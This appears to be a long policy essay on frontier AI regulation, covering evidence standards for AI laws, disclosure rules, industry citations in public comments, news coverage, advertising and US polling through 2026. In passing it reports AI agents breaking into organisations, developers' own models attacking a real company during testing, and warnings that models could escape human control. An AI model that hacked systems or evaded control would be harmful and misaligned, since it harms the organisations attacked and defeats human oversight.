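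Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can easily catch a model making openly hateful statements and train it to stop, but the same model may still associate different groups with different words and ideas in ways that are hard to detect. Casper and colleagues also cite a review that found many tests meant to measure whether models are harmless mostly measured how capable they were.

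Unprecedented disasters are the hardest case for evidence-based policy, because there is no record of them until one happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and those successes made engineers take safety warnings less seriously. But nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety, because even if every launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed 39% of the time.

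Casper and colleagues then print three quotations that sound very much alike, with the subject blanked out, and invite the reader to guess who was speaking. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and the third is from the letter that Lofgren and her colleagues sent Newsom about SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

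*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), by the expert group Newsom set up after the veto, examines the same two industries. According to the report, the American Cancer Society had found by 1954 that the death rate was 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one mild sentence on each pack. The oil industry's record is similar. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after its own task force had heard that climate change could halt the growth of the world economy.

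Finally, Casper and colleagues accuse some of the seventeen researchers of hiding their interests. Five had ties to companies but listed only their universities and research institutes. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl). In October 2024 a note appeared with the article saying several authors had other affiliations, but it did not name them.

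### What shared words and company ties can prove

A demand for more evidence can come from honest doubt or from a wish to hide something. The tobacco and oil companies acted in bad faith because their private research contradicted what they told the public. Nobody has shown that Lofgren or the seventeen researchers knew of evidence they were denying. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives, and the AI developers' disclosures about their own models support the distinction.

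The history is also a strong argument for a different lesson from Green's, that companies should have to disclose what they know. If legislators in the late 1950s had been able to read the tobacco companies' files, they could have met a demanding standard of proof and still acted years earlier. The companies caused the delay by hiding evidence and exaggerating doubt. The history is a weaker argument against asking for proof, which in some fields protects the public. The law requires a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so the demand for evidence holds back the product. In the AI debate, people who ask for evidence usually put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a rule.

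Leaving out the five affiliations was wrong whatever the motive, because readers of an article about regulation needed to know that one author worked for Meta, which opposed SB 1047. But the ties do not show that the article served the companies' interests. Meta was the only frontier developer among the five. The article also called for more transparency, a possible registry of capable models and reporting of incidents such as model theft, which a developer's lobbyist would be unlikely to propose.

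Li had criticised SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Newsom then chose her to help lead the state's new expert group. Axios reported that Google thanked Newsom for his leadership and looked forward to working with the initiative. The group's report became the basis of SB 53, though a suspicious reader would have expected it to recommend doing nothing. Li's ties may still have affected what the group left out, such as new liability for developers, but we can't tell from the text. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as one camp, and they thank two of the seventeen for discussing the subject with them.

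A better test of good faith is whether people who say there is too little evidence also support rules that would produce more. The seventeen researchers do. Casado is harder to judge. The founders of his firm fund Leading the Future, which opposes separate state AI laws, including those that make developers disclose their safety practices. It says it wants national rules instead, so the answer depends on whether those rules would require as much disclosure. OpenAI opposed SB 53, which was mostly a disclosure law, but it objected to the cost rather than to a lack of evidence.

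### Why waiting can keep the evidence from appearing

Unless the law requires AI developers to produce evidence about frontier risk, they can choose not to, and the threat of lawsuits can give them a reason. Lawyers commonly warn companies against putting product dangers in writing, because plaintiffs may later show the documents to a jury. Casper and colleagues quote a guide for companies that gives this advice, and they cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case in which internal documents hurt the car maker. If engineers follow this advice, legislators may find no written evidence of danger and so see no reason to require companies to keep records.

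The circle isn't closed, however, because a lot of evidence did appear without a legal duty. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues list what developers had published in the nine months after the veto:

- OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats.
- Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
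- Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks.

Newsom's decision to wait for better evidence therefore did less harm than one would expect from Casper and colleagues' argument, at least in this case. But the companies chose what to test and when to publish, and no law required them to keep testing or publishing.

Waiting can also make a problem harder to fix. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program intended to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Researchers had described the weaknesses of networked computers long before, but officials mostly dealt with incidents one at a time. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its insecure design was very difficult to change. AI systems could become similarly hard to change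 as other software comes to depend on them. But early rules, such as thresholds based on computing power, can outlast their usefulness. The California group recommended thresholds that officials can revise or replace.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared", particularly if capabilities improve suddenly. The dilemma is much weaker for a rule that only makes a developer report what its model did in testing than for a rule that would stop the model's release.

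### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on this difference. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is about process. They accept that a poor understanding of the risks can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules would improve the understanding. SB 1047 contained both kinds, and SB 53 kept mostly the process rules.

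The paper then lists 15 goals for evidence-seeking policy, meaning rules whose purpose is to produce evidence about risk. Developers would have to register their frontier models, even those they use only internally. They would report their own risk assessments and have an outside body assess the risks too. They would document their computing resources, their security measures and any procedure for shutting a model down, and report serious incidents promptly. The public would get redacted versions of these documents, and officials would get the full text. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, so a company with unusually careless practices would be at a disadvantage in a lawsuit. The law would also protect employees who report violations.

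Casper and colleagues checked how many of the 15 goals seven governments had met by February 2025:

| | Met | Partly met or proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada had each met only one goal, creating a government AI institute. No government let courts compare documents in the way the paper proposed. The table counts a law as soon as it exists, so it doesn't measure enforcement, and it gives a registry the same weight as an outside audit. It is also out of date for the United States, where California and New York now require safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois requires outside audits.

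For each provision that companies want removed, legislators can ask whether it restricts developers or produces evidence. Doubt about the risks was a fair reason for California to drop the ban on releasing dangerous models, but not to delete outside audits from the draft of SB 53, because audits are one of the best ways to reduce that doubt.

Casper and colleagues expect two objections and answer both well. The first is that the 15 goals would burden developers. They answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, including risk assessment, the most demanding part. The second is that the information would lead to stricter laws. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society does not need protection from knowing about the products it uses.

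They are too quick to call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible". They have paperwork in mind, but an administration willing to punish a developer for its criticism, as a federal judge found in Anthropic's case, could use a detailed register of models and computing resources to put pressure on a company it disliked. Detailed documents can also help thieves and attackers, and frank admissions in them invite lawsuits. The case for disclosure still holds, but these risks are a reason to give the register to an independent body and limit how officials may use it. A company can also comply by publishing a long safety plan that nobody checks, which is why the outside assessments matter more than most of the list.

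### Where the two sides now agree

The disagreement has narrowed a lot since 2024. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues count historical comparisons, simulations and attempts to make models misbehave as evidence, not only observed harm. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They also call for "evidence-generating policy", which is very close to what Casper and colleagues want.

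All seventeen researchers signed a follow-up article in July 2025 with three co-authors from the California group. They cited the paper by their critics, Casper and colleagues, and conceded that people had sometimes used the language of evidence to justify inaction. They asked governments to require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices to the public as well as to officials. They also argued that outside testers should reveal whether the developer pays them and whether it can stop them from publishing unfavorable results, and that researchers who probe models in good faith should have legal protection. This time the authors listed their interests, and at least eight of the twenty had ties to for-profit companies, including Sanjeev Arora, who worked part-time for Meta.

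They still disagree about when evidence would be strong enough to justify a substantive rule, or have not said. The July 2025 article suggests "if-then" protocols, in which policymakers agree beforehand what they will do if certain evidence appears. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in 20 years could both accept such a plan. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed a similar blueprint in 2024, which matched possible events to policy responses, and Casper and colleagues complained that it was unworkably vague. The complaint was fair, because the blueprint contained no worked examples. A protocol is only useful if it names a test, a score and a response, and if someone other than the developer runs the test.

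Marginal risk has its own problem, because the standard depends on what counts as an existing tool. If officials compare each new model with the best one already on sale, every model may look acceptable. If ten successive models each make an attack 10% easier than the last, no single release seems alarming, but together they make the attack about 2.6 times as easy. Comparing every model with a search engine, as the seventeen researchers proposed in 2024, avoids this, but only until someone argues that last year's model should count as an existing tool too.

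### What businesses cited when officials asked for comments

In their analysis of public comments to regulators, Tran and colleagues estimate that a business comment of typical length contained about four citations, fewer than a comment from any other kind of organisation. Businesses cited mainly websites, about six times as often as research articles. One might expect companies that wanted policy to rest on evidence to cite more of it.

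The result counts against information capture. Tran and colleagues think it also conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a possible delaying tactic. The conflict is real but smaller than it looks. A company that asks others to prove a risk may feel no need to cite anything itself, and the firms that wrote the business comments may not be the ones that call for evidence-based policy. Tran and colleagues do not compare the two groups. But companies also claim that rules will slow innovation or drive investment away, and these claims need evidence as much as claims about risk do. CCIA's $600 billion estimate shows how weak that evidence can be.

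They also looked at who cites their own work. Just 38 commenters, about 5% of the total, made 54.8% of all the self-citations. They included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so the habit belongs to particular organisations and not to industry as a whole. For research papers, the figures were:

| Commenters | Research papers cited | Own papers | Own papers not yet peer-reviewed |
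|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 1,146 | 462 (40.3%) | 178 (38.5%) |
| Businesses | 748 | 117 (15.6%) | 75 (64.1%) |
| Governments | 173 | 27 (15.6%) | 5 (18.5%) |
| Civil society | 1,302 | 179 (13.7%) | 87 (48.6%) |
| Trade associations | 443 | 7 (1.6%) | 2 (28.6%) |

Tran and colleagues write that businesses cite their own research most often, but their own table shows that universities do. Businesses do stand out for how many of their own papers they cite as preprints, which are released before peer review. Preprints made up 64.1% of these citations. This could mean that companies present regulators with claims nobody has checked. But the figure rests on only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI. They made up 41.9% of all the research papers that commenters cited, and commenter type made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for comment length and repeat commenters.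 Tran and colleagues leave the finding for others to follow up.

The study has other limits. The researchers began with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, so the results describe long PDF submissions, not all the comments the agencies received. They did not check whether a source supported the claim it was attached to, so a comment with ten irrelevant citations scores higher than one with two good ones. They also don't know what was on the websites that businesses cited, which could include developers' system cards. A system card may be a developer's most important evidence on frontier risk. The method for spotting self-citations works better for research papers than for websites, so it could easily miss a developer citing its own system card.

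Nobody knows whether the citations changed any decision, because many of the proposals have not yet led to rules. Everyone can also see who said what in written comments, whereas an official who hears a company's claim at a private dinner has no list of references to check.

### Evidence in the Senate's AI hearings

Congressional hearings are public too, but witnesses there can make large claims without citing anything. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, grouped by theme the statements in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it because the alternative is China. Senators also expressed these ideas.

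Her best example concerns AI's promised benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company was building tools that might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer and stopping climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out Altman's qualification. Leach argues that forecasts like these took the place of evidence and drew attention away from harms that people were already suffering. If so, the senators applied a lower standard to promised benefits than Lofgren applied to predicted harms a year later. Anyone who wants to measure AI's risks against existing tools should measure its benefits the same way, for example by asking how much a model adds to what cancer researchers can already do.

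Leach has a weaker case that the senators got their ideas from the companies. She pairs a remark by William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken it from him. Senator Chris Coons also raised his concern about Chinese AI at the first hearing. Both senators may have got these ideas from lobbyists or newspapers, or already held them. The largest claim about benefits, that artificial general intelligence would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development.

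Leach also overstates how far industry dominated the witness list. She writes that industry supplied ten of 16 participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. It labels eight of them simply as technology industry, including three from small companies who testified about election deepfakes. Only Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke for frontier developers. The last hearing focused on insiders' perspectives, and its witnesses included a former OpenAI employee and a former Google researcher. Her method can identify ideas both groups shared, but she gives examples without counting how often each idea came up or how often a senator challenged it.

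## How do companies shape what the public believes about frontier risk?

Most people learn about frontier risk from news reports, videos and advertisements, or from using a chatbot, though people learn little about what an unreleased model can do by using a chatbot. AI companies have some influence over all of these sources. Journalists quote company staff, companies choose when to announce a model, and some companies also advertise, pay news outlets or own the platforms where people read the news.

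### Whom journalists quote

Birhane and colleagues argue that mainstream coverage of AI consistently follows the views of large technology companies. They cite an analysis of 1,000 articles in which journalists quoted companies far more often than anyone else, and none of the 25 most-quoted people and organisations came from civil society. They also cite a finding that the New York Times quoted people from technology companies 67% of the time and people from civil society 6% of the time.

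The 1,000 articles come from a 2023 study by Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden for Rootcause, which Tanner founded. According to The Maybe's *Insight Session*, which announces a talk by Tanner, the study covered 30,000 YouTube videos and thousands of print articles, so the 1,000 were probably only part of the material. About 40% of the print articles were corporate news or pieces on AI trends.

A list of the 25 most-quoted names is a poor measure of how often journalists quote civil society, because the sector consists of many small organisations. If reporters quoted OpenAI 50 times and 100 advocacy groups five times each, the groups would have ten times as many quotations as OpenAI, but only OpenAI would be likely to make the list. The European AI & Society Fund, which supported the research, writes in *Shaping the AI debate* that industry representatives "monopolise" coverage of AI, which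 is more than a ranking can show. The Fund gives money to groups that challenge AI companies, so it has a reason to want those groups heard more.

The New York Times figure comes from Hanna Barakat, a researcher at The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of the newspaper's articles from January to March 2024 and sorted the people in them by where they worked. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology. Barakat's *Selective Perspectives* reports that civil society made up 6% of the people quoted and 3.5% of those mentioned. These are shares of people, while Birhane and colleagues present the 6% as a share of quotations. The two could differ if reporters quote the same executives repeatedly. Comparing 67% with 6% also leaves out the other 27%, who worked in universities,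 government and elsewhere.

The sample covers three months of one newspaper, and neither of Barakat's summaries gives the number of articles. Some of the articles were business news, such as a story about a lawsuit by Elon Musk's X against a group that researches hate speech. Musk also sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024, which must have put him and Altman in many stories. A newspaper can hardly cover a lawsuit between technology executives without quoting people in the industry. For frontier risk, it would be more useful to know whom reporters quote in articles about danger and regulation, but the published figures do not separate those articles from the rest.

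Barakat's evidence about how the paper described its sources is mixed. The paper called company insiders "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". She thinks this subtly influences whom readers trust, but "outside" may just mean that the professor did not work for the company. She also objects that "chatbot" appeared 180 times and technical terms such as "large language models" fewer than 20 times, but "chatbot" is the word most readers know. Her report quotes Abeba Birhane, who said that reporters become a "PR machine", and Birhane's team later cited the report, so the two sources are less independent than they look.

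### Older and newer counts

Researchers in several countries have found similar patterns. A 2018 study of British news led by J. Scott Brennen found that 33% of sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to Nieman Lab. Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* reports that, among the AI scholars it studied, the 16% with company ties received 64.8% of news mentions but only 18.3% of academic citations. A few famous scientists at large companies could account for much of that gap, but it suggests that reporters were not choosing scholars by their academic standing. In Canada, computer scientists and their institutions dominated the coverage and critics were scarce, according to The Conversation's *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*.

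Nobody seems to have repeated the quotation counts on news from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) by the media-measurement firm Carma, which measured how much reporters wrote about each company but not whom they quoted. It covered 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 leading outlets across 37 markets. OpenAI accounted for 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic for 4%. Carma also concluded that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had not earned it much more favourable coverage than its rivals received.

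| Study | News covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen's UK study | 2018 | Sources | 33% from industry |
| Rootcause | Published 2023 | The 25 most-quoted names | None from civil society |
| Barakat | The New York Times, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% from technology companies, 6% from civil society |
| *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) | Brazilian news | The 20 most-named entities | 15 related to large technology companies |
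| Carma | 500 outlets, 2025 | Coverage of AI companies | OpenAI 22%, Anthropic 4% |

The rows are hard to compare because the British study covered several outlets and Barakat's covered a single American newspaper, so industry's share did not necessarily double between them. The studies show fairly well that news about AI centres on companies, but they show much less about whether it favours them.

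### Prominent but not popular

*Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers found the coverage more critical than people had assumed, although the papers were fascinated by ChatGPT. The study shared one newspaper with Barakat's, but its period ended three months before Barakat's began. Both studies' findings may be right, because a reporter can rely on industry sources and still be sceptical of them.

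*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that AI news emphasises caution much more in North America than elsewhere. Most of that difference shrinks once the researchers adjust for how negative North American news is in general. North American reporters seem to write about AI as they write about most things. If so, the cautious tone comes partly from journalists' habits, which companies did not choose and cannot easily change.

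### Announcing a model

Companies have more control over timing. In Brennen's British study, nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A reporter covering a new model on release day depends on the developer's blog post, chosen benchmarks and system card, because outsiders have had little or no time to test it.

A company can publicize a model's test results months before outsiders can check them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark whose creation OpenAI had funded. The public could not use o3 until April 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, then tested the released model and got about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power, a different version of the model and possibly a different set of problems, so its number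 was not false, but it was the only one readers had for four months.

A company can also shape what the public learns about a model's dangers. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it limited the model to defensive cybersecurity work, so most reporters had to rely on Anthropic and its partners for information about what the model could do. Restricting a dangerous model is sensible, whether or not Anthropic also gained from the warning, but the company still decided which of the model's abilities people heard about first.

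Companies sometimes lose control of a launch. In November 2024, artists with early access to OpenAI's video model Sora briefly opened it to the public without permission. They complained that OpenAI had to approve anything they made with the model before they could share it, and that the programme was more about publicity than testing. Companies lost much more control in the incidents of summer 2026, because a victim announced the worst of them before the developer knew it was responsible.

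### Advertising

The companies' paid campaigns deal mostly with subjects other than frontier risk. Birhane and colleagues cite a December 2025 Politico report on a multimillion-dollar Meta campaign that presented data centres as good for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. In November 2025, Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to Leading the Future, announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI law.

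| Sponsor | Budget | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Several million dollars | Data centres help small towns |
| Build American AI | $10 million | One national AI law instead of many state laws |

None of this is a claim that frontier models are safe. An ad about a risk that most viewers had never considered might only draw their attention to it, so silence could be the better strategy. Birhane and colleagues also mention an open letter in which hundreds of chief executives present a choice between regulation and innovation. Readers who accept that choice can oppose a law without forming any view about the danger it addresses.

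Payments to influencers are harder to track than television ads. In the United States, influencers paid to praise a product must say so. But the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, declined in 2023 to require influencers to disclose payments from political campaigns. Viewers may mistake a paid video about AI policy for the speaker's own opinion, and published estimates of AI advertising probably miss some of this spending.

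The companies' critics also pay to change how people talk about AI. The European AI & Society Fund has a €2 million programme to help groups tell their own stories about data centres, jobs and young people. It found that many of these groups lack communications specialists and an agreed picture of what they would like AI to become.

### Owning and paying the press

Birhane and colleagues adopt the economist Joseph Stiglitz's four ways to capture the media: ownership, financial incentives, censorship, and cognitive capture, in which journalists come to see the subject as the industry does. In its *Media Capture Report* (2026), the advocacy group MediaJustice similarly argues that "tech oligarchs" buy media companies, make others dependent on their money and AI partnerships, and control the platforms where most people get their information.

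Elon Musk, whose companies include both xAI and the social network X, is the clearest case of a frontier developer owning a media platform. He can affect what millions of people see about xAI, its rivals and their safety records. To show that he has done so to change beliefs about frontier risk, researchers would need data on how X ranks posts, which only the company has.

Licensing deals are a more common tie. OpenAI has paid many publishers to use their articles, including News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal. News reports valued that agreement, signed in 2024, at more than $250 million over five years. Such a contract gives a publisher a reason to go easy on OpenAI. But in 2026 the Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, and it broke the news that the company was shelving a model after internal safety tests. These stories are evidence against the idea that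 the contract keeps the Journal from publishing unfavorable news about OpenAI, but they don't rule out subtler influence, because stories that an editor dropped would not show up in the archive.

The New York Times fits the theory even less well. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, days before the start of Barakat's sample. If the paper still quoted mostly technology people, neither ownership nor money from OpenAI can explain it. Reporters may rely on the companies because the companies have the news, return calls and employ people who can explain how the systems work.

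MediaJustice says that the media do not cover local fights over data centres honestly, but the subject still reached voters. By November, data centres were on the ballot in dozens of places, and opponents of development won 40 of 41 local votes, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

### What Americans say about AI

Polls do not show that all this has made people like AI. The longest consistent series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in August 2023 and was still 50% in June 2025. The jump came after the release of ChatGPT and a few months after the heads of the leading laboratories signed a public statement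 about the risk of extinction. Pew's question can't show which of these mattered more.

Public opinion moved in the companies' favour for a while. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, and stayed there in 2025. Most people chose the middle answer, that AI did equal amounts of harm and good. This matters for the 2026 polls, because a question without a middle answer pushes many of those people to one side.

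| Poll | Date | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June 2025 | 5,023 adults | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited than concerned |
| Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* | 14–17 November 2025 | 1,005 registered voters | 37% say AI is a good thing for society |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 2026 | Americans | 73% say companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm |
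| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | Adults in Ipsos's online panel | 57% say AI is bad for society, 42% good |
| NBC exit poll | November 2026 | Midterm voters | Two thirds say AI will harm society more than help |

The share of people who called AI good for society rose from 37% in the Fox News poll to 42% in the October 2026 poll, in a year of hacks and local revolts over data centres. The rise probably means nothing, because the two polls had different wording and sampled different groups. None of the questions in the table was asked both before and after the summer of 2026, so the table can't show how much that summer changed people's minds.

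People judge AI's effect on their own lives separately from its effect on society. In Fox News' poll, half of voters said AI was good for their day-to-day lives. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in October 2026, 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Only 2% thought AI extremely good for society, while 17% thought it extremely bad. People under 30 were the most negative age group, at 65%, though they are among the heaviest users of chatbots. The product ought to be the companies' best advertisement, but millions of satisfied users have not made the industry popular.

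### What the exit poll measured

After the midterms, many reports said that 56% of voters had called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) describes NBC's finding this way. But Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives the same numbers, 23% crucial and 33% major, for data centres alone, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also refers to "AI data centers". The 56% figure is therefore probably about data centres rather than AI models, and certainly not about frontier risk.

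CBS and NBC were most likely reporting the same interviews, so CBS's figure probably doesn't independently confirm NBC's. The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* reports that one firm, SSRS, ran the exit polls for a group of media organisations that included the main television networks. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) describes interviewers at more than 450 polling places in 15 states, along with telephone and online interviews, and an expected national sample of over 75,000. A sample that large keeps random error small, but it doesn't make an ambiguous question any clearer.

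Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, got a very different result. In his post-election poll, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, Mills reports. The difference is probably due to how the questions were asked. The exit poll let voters rate as many things important as they liked, and nearly nine in ten put the cost of living in the top two categories of importance, whereas Cygnal seems to have made people choose. CNN's version asked for voters' top concern, and the six issues that The Blaze lists add up to 100%, so AI was probably not an option.

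When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents still put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Few people voted because of AI, but many would welcome regulation. A legislator who wants a strict law can count on public approval, but has less reason to expect voters to punish anyone who blocks it.

### Concern about AI and knowledge of the evidence

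The polls measure a mood more than a belief about frontier risk. The October 2026 poll came closest, by asking people to rate particular dangers:

| Possible effect of AI | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

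Hacking ranked first, in a year when AI agents had broken into several organisations. But people can believe that AI will hack secure systems because of a news story, a film or an old email scam. Their answers don't show whether they know that developers' own models carried out some of the attacks during testing, the fact that matters for safety law. Similarly, when 73% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said companies had not done enough, most of them may have been thinking about job losses, fake videos or children's use of chatbots.

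Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a Newsweek event that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was moving too fast and out of their control. An August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), also found no single reason for opposition to data centres. When people explained in their own words why they opposed them, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 10% their utility bills, and 13% a broad distrust of AI and its makers, the only one of these reasons that extends to the models themselves.

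Pollsters have occasionally tested what the public knows about AI. In December 2022, Pew asked people to identify the uses of AI in six everyday situations, such as a fitness tracker or a chatbot that answers customers' questions, and 30% got all six right. A similar quiz on frontier risk might ask whether developers in the United States must let the government test a model before release (they don't have to), or whether any developer has reported that its models attacked a real company (several have). Someone who got the first question wrong might think a testing law unnecessary. The results would be a much better guide to what companies have kept from the public than another question on whether AI is good or bad.

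The public also misses details that go unreported. If a developer tests a model for two days and reports that it found no dangerous ability, a newspaper will usually report the result but not how long the testing lasted.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Some critics of the industry make the opposite complaint, that its leaders talk about danger too much. In their view, stories about AI ending humanity distract from harms people already suffer, such as biased hiring software or invasive surveillance, which suits companies that would rather not answer for those harms. Such stories do have an audience: Rootcause found that YouTube videos about global or existential risk get far more plays each than other AI content.

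Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people worry less about present harms. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then measured how worried participants were about different harms. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not change how much they worried about present harms. In every group, present harms worried people much more than extinction did, which matches the October 2026 poll.

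Participants answered right after reading a few headlines, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of reading such stories for years. The distraction argument is also partly about Senate hearings and front pages, which have limited room for competing issues even if readers can worry about both. Testing that version would require checking whether coverage or hearings on discrimination and surveillance fell when attention to extinction rose. For now, the evidence counts against the claim that warnings change what individuals care about, but leaves open whether they change what institutions do.

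Warnings from AI companies may also hurt the companies. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the same Newsweek event that executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. He connected those anxieties to an older distrust of social media companies that AI developers inherited. Hoes and Gilardi's results fit his account, since their headlines added a worry without reducing any others.

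### Attention and approval

Media researchers have long distinguished prominence from popularity. In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and found that the issues the voters ranked as most important closely matched those most prominent in the news. Their study led to the idea of agenda-setting, that news coverage influences which subjects people think about more than what they conclude about them. Dennis Chong and James Druckman later showed that the way a message presents an issue can change opinions, but that the effect largely disappears when people also hear an equally strong opposing argument.

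AI companies operate in the second kind of setting, where their claims about cures and growth compete with their own warnings, their rivals' warnings, reports of hacks, local campaigns and residents' experience of generator noise from nearby data centres. Even a great deal of advertising could leave this unchanged. The companies also have only partial control over which AI topics get attention. They put new models and their abilities at the centre of the news, but residents and political candidates made data centres a national issue against the companies' wishes.

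Companies' detailed claims are often harder to dispute than broad ones, such as the claim that AI will cure cancer. Very few outsiders can challenge a developer's account of how its unreleased model did on a test.

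## Are the companies' own warnings a bid for favourable rules?

Developers have made some claims that make their unreleased models look dangerous. Since 2023, AI executives have warned that their products could help terrorists make biological weapons or escape human control. Companies rarely describe their own products this way, and critics suspect that AI companies benefit from the warnings.

Warning of danger could benefit the companies in several ways. A product that might overwhelm humanity sounds powerful, which helps a company that is raising money. Frightened legislators may pass rules that a large developer can easily afford to comply with and a startup can't. Some rules would be even harder on developers of open-weight models, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. And a company that seems to take the danger seriously may persuade officials to leave safety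 standards to the industry.

### The charge of fear-mongering

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing that a federal agency should license large AI models and that models should have to pass tests before release. Econlib, a free-market economics website, called these measures "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry". That July, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the machine learning group fast.ai, made a related case for open models. It argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that cannot be used for blackmail, so a rule that demands such a guarantee favours companies that keep the full model to themselves and sell a restricted service. By contrast, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published in November during the AI Safety Summit in Britain,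 argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture and that smaller challengers also ask for government intervention.

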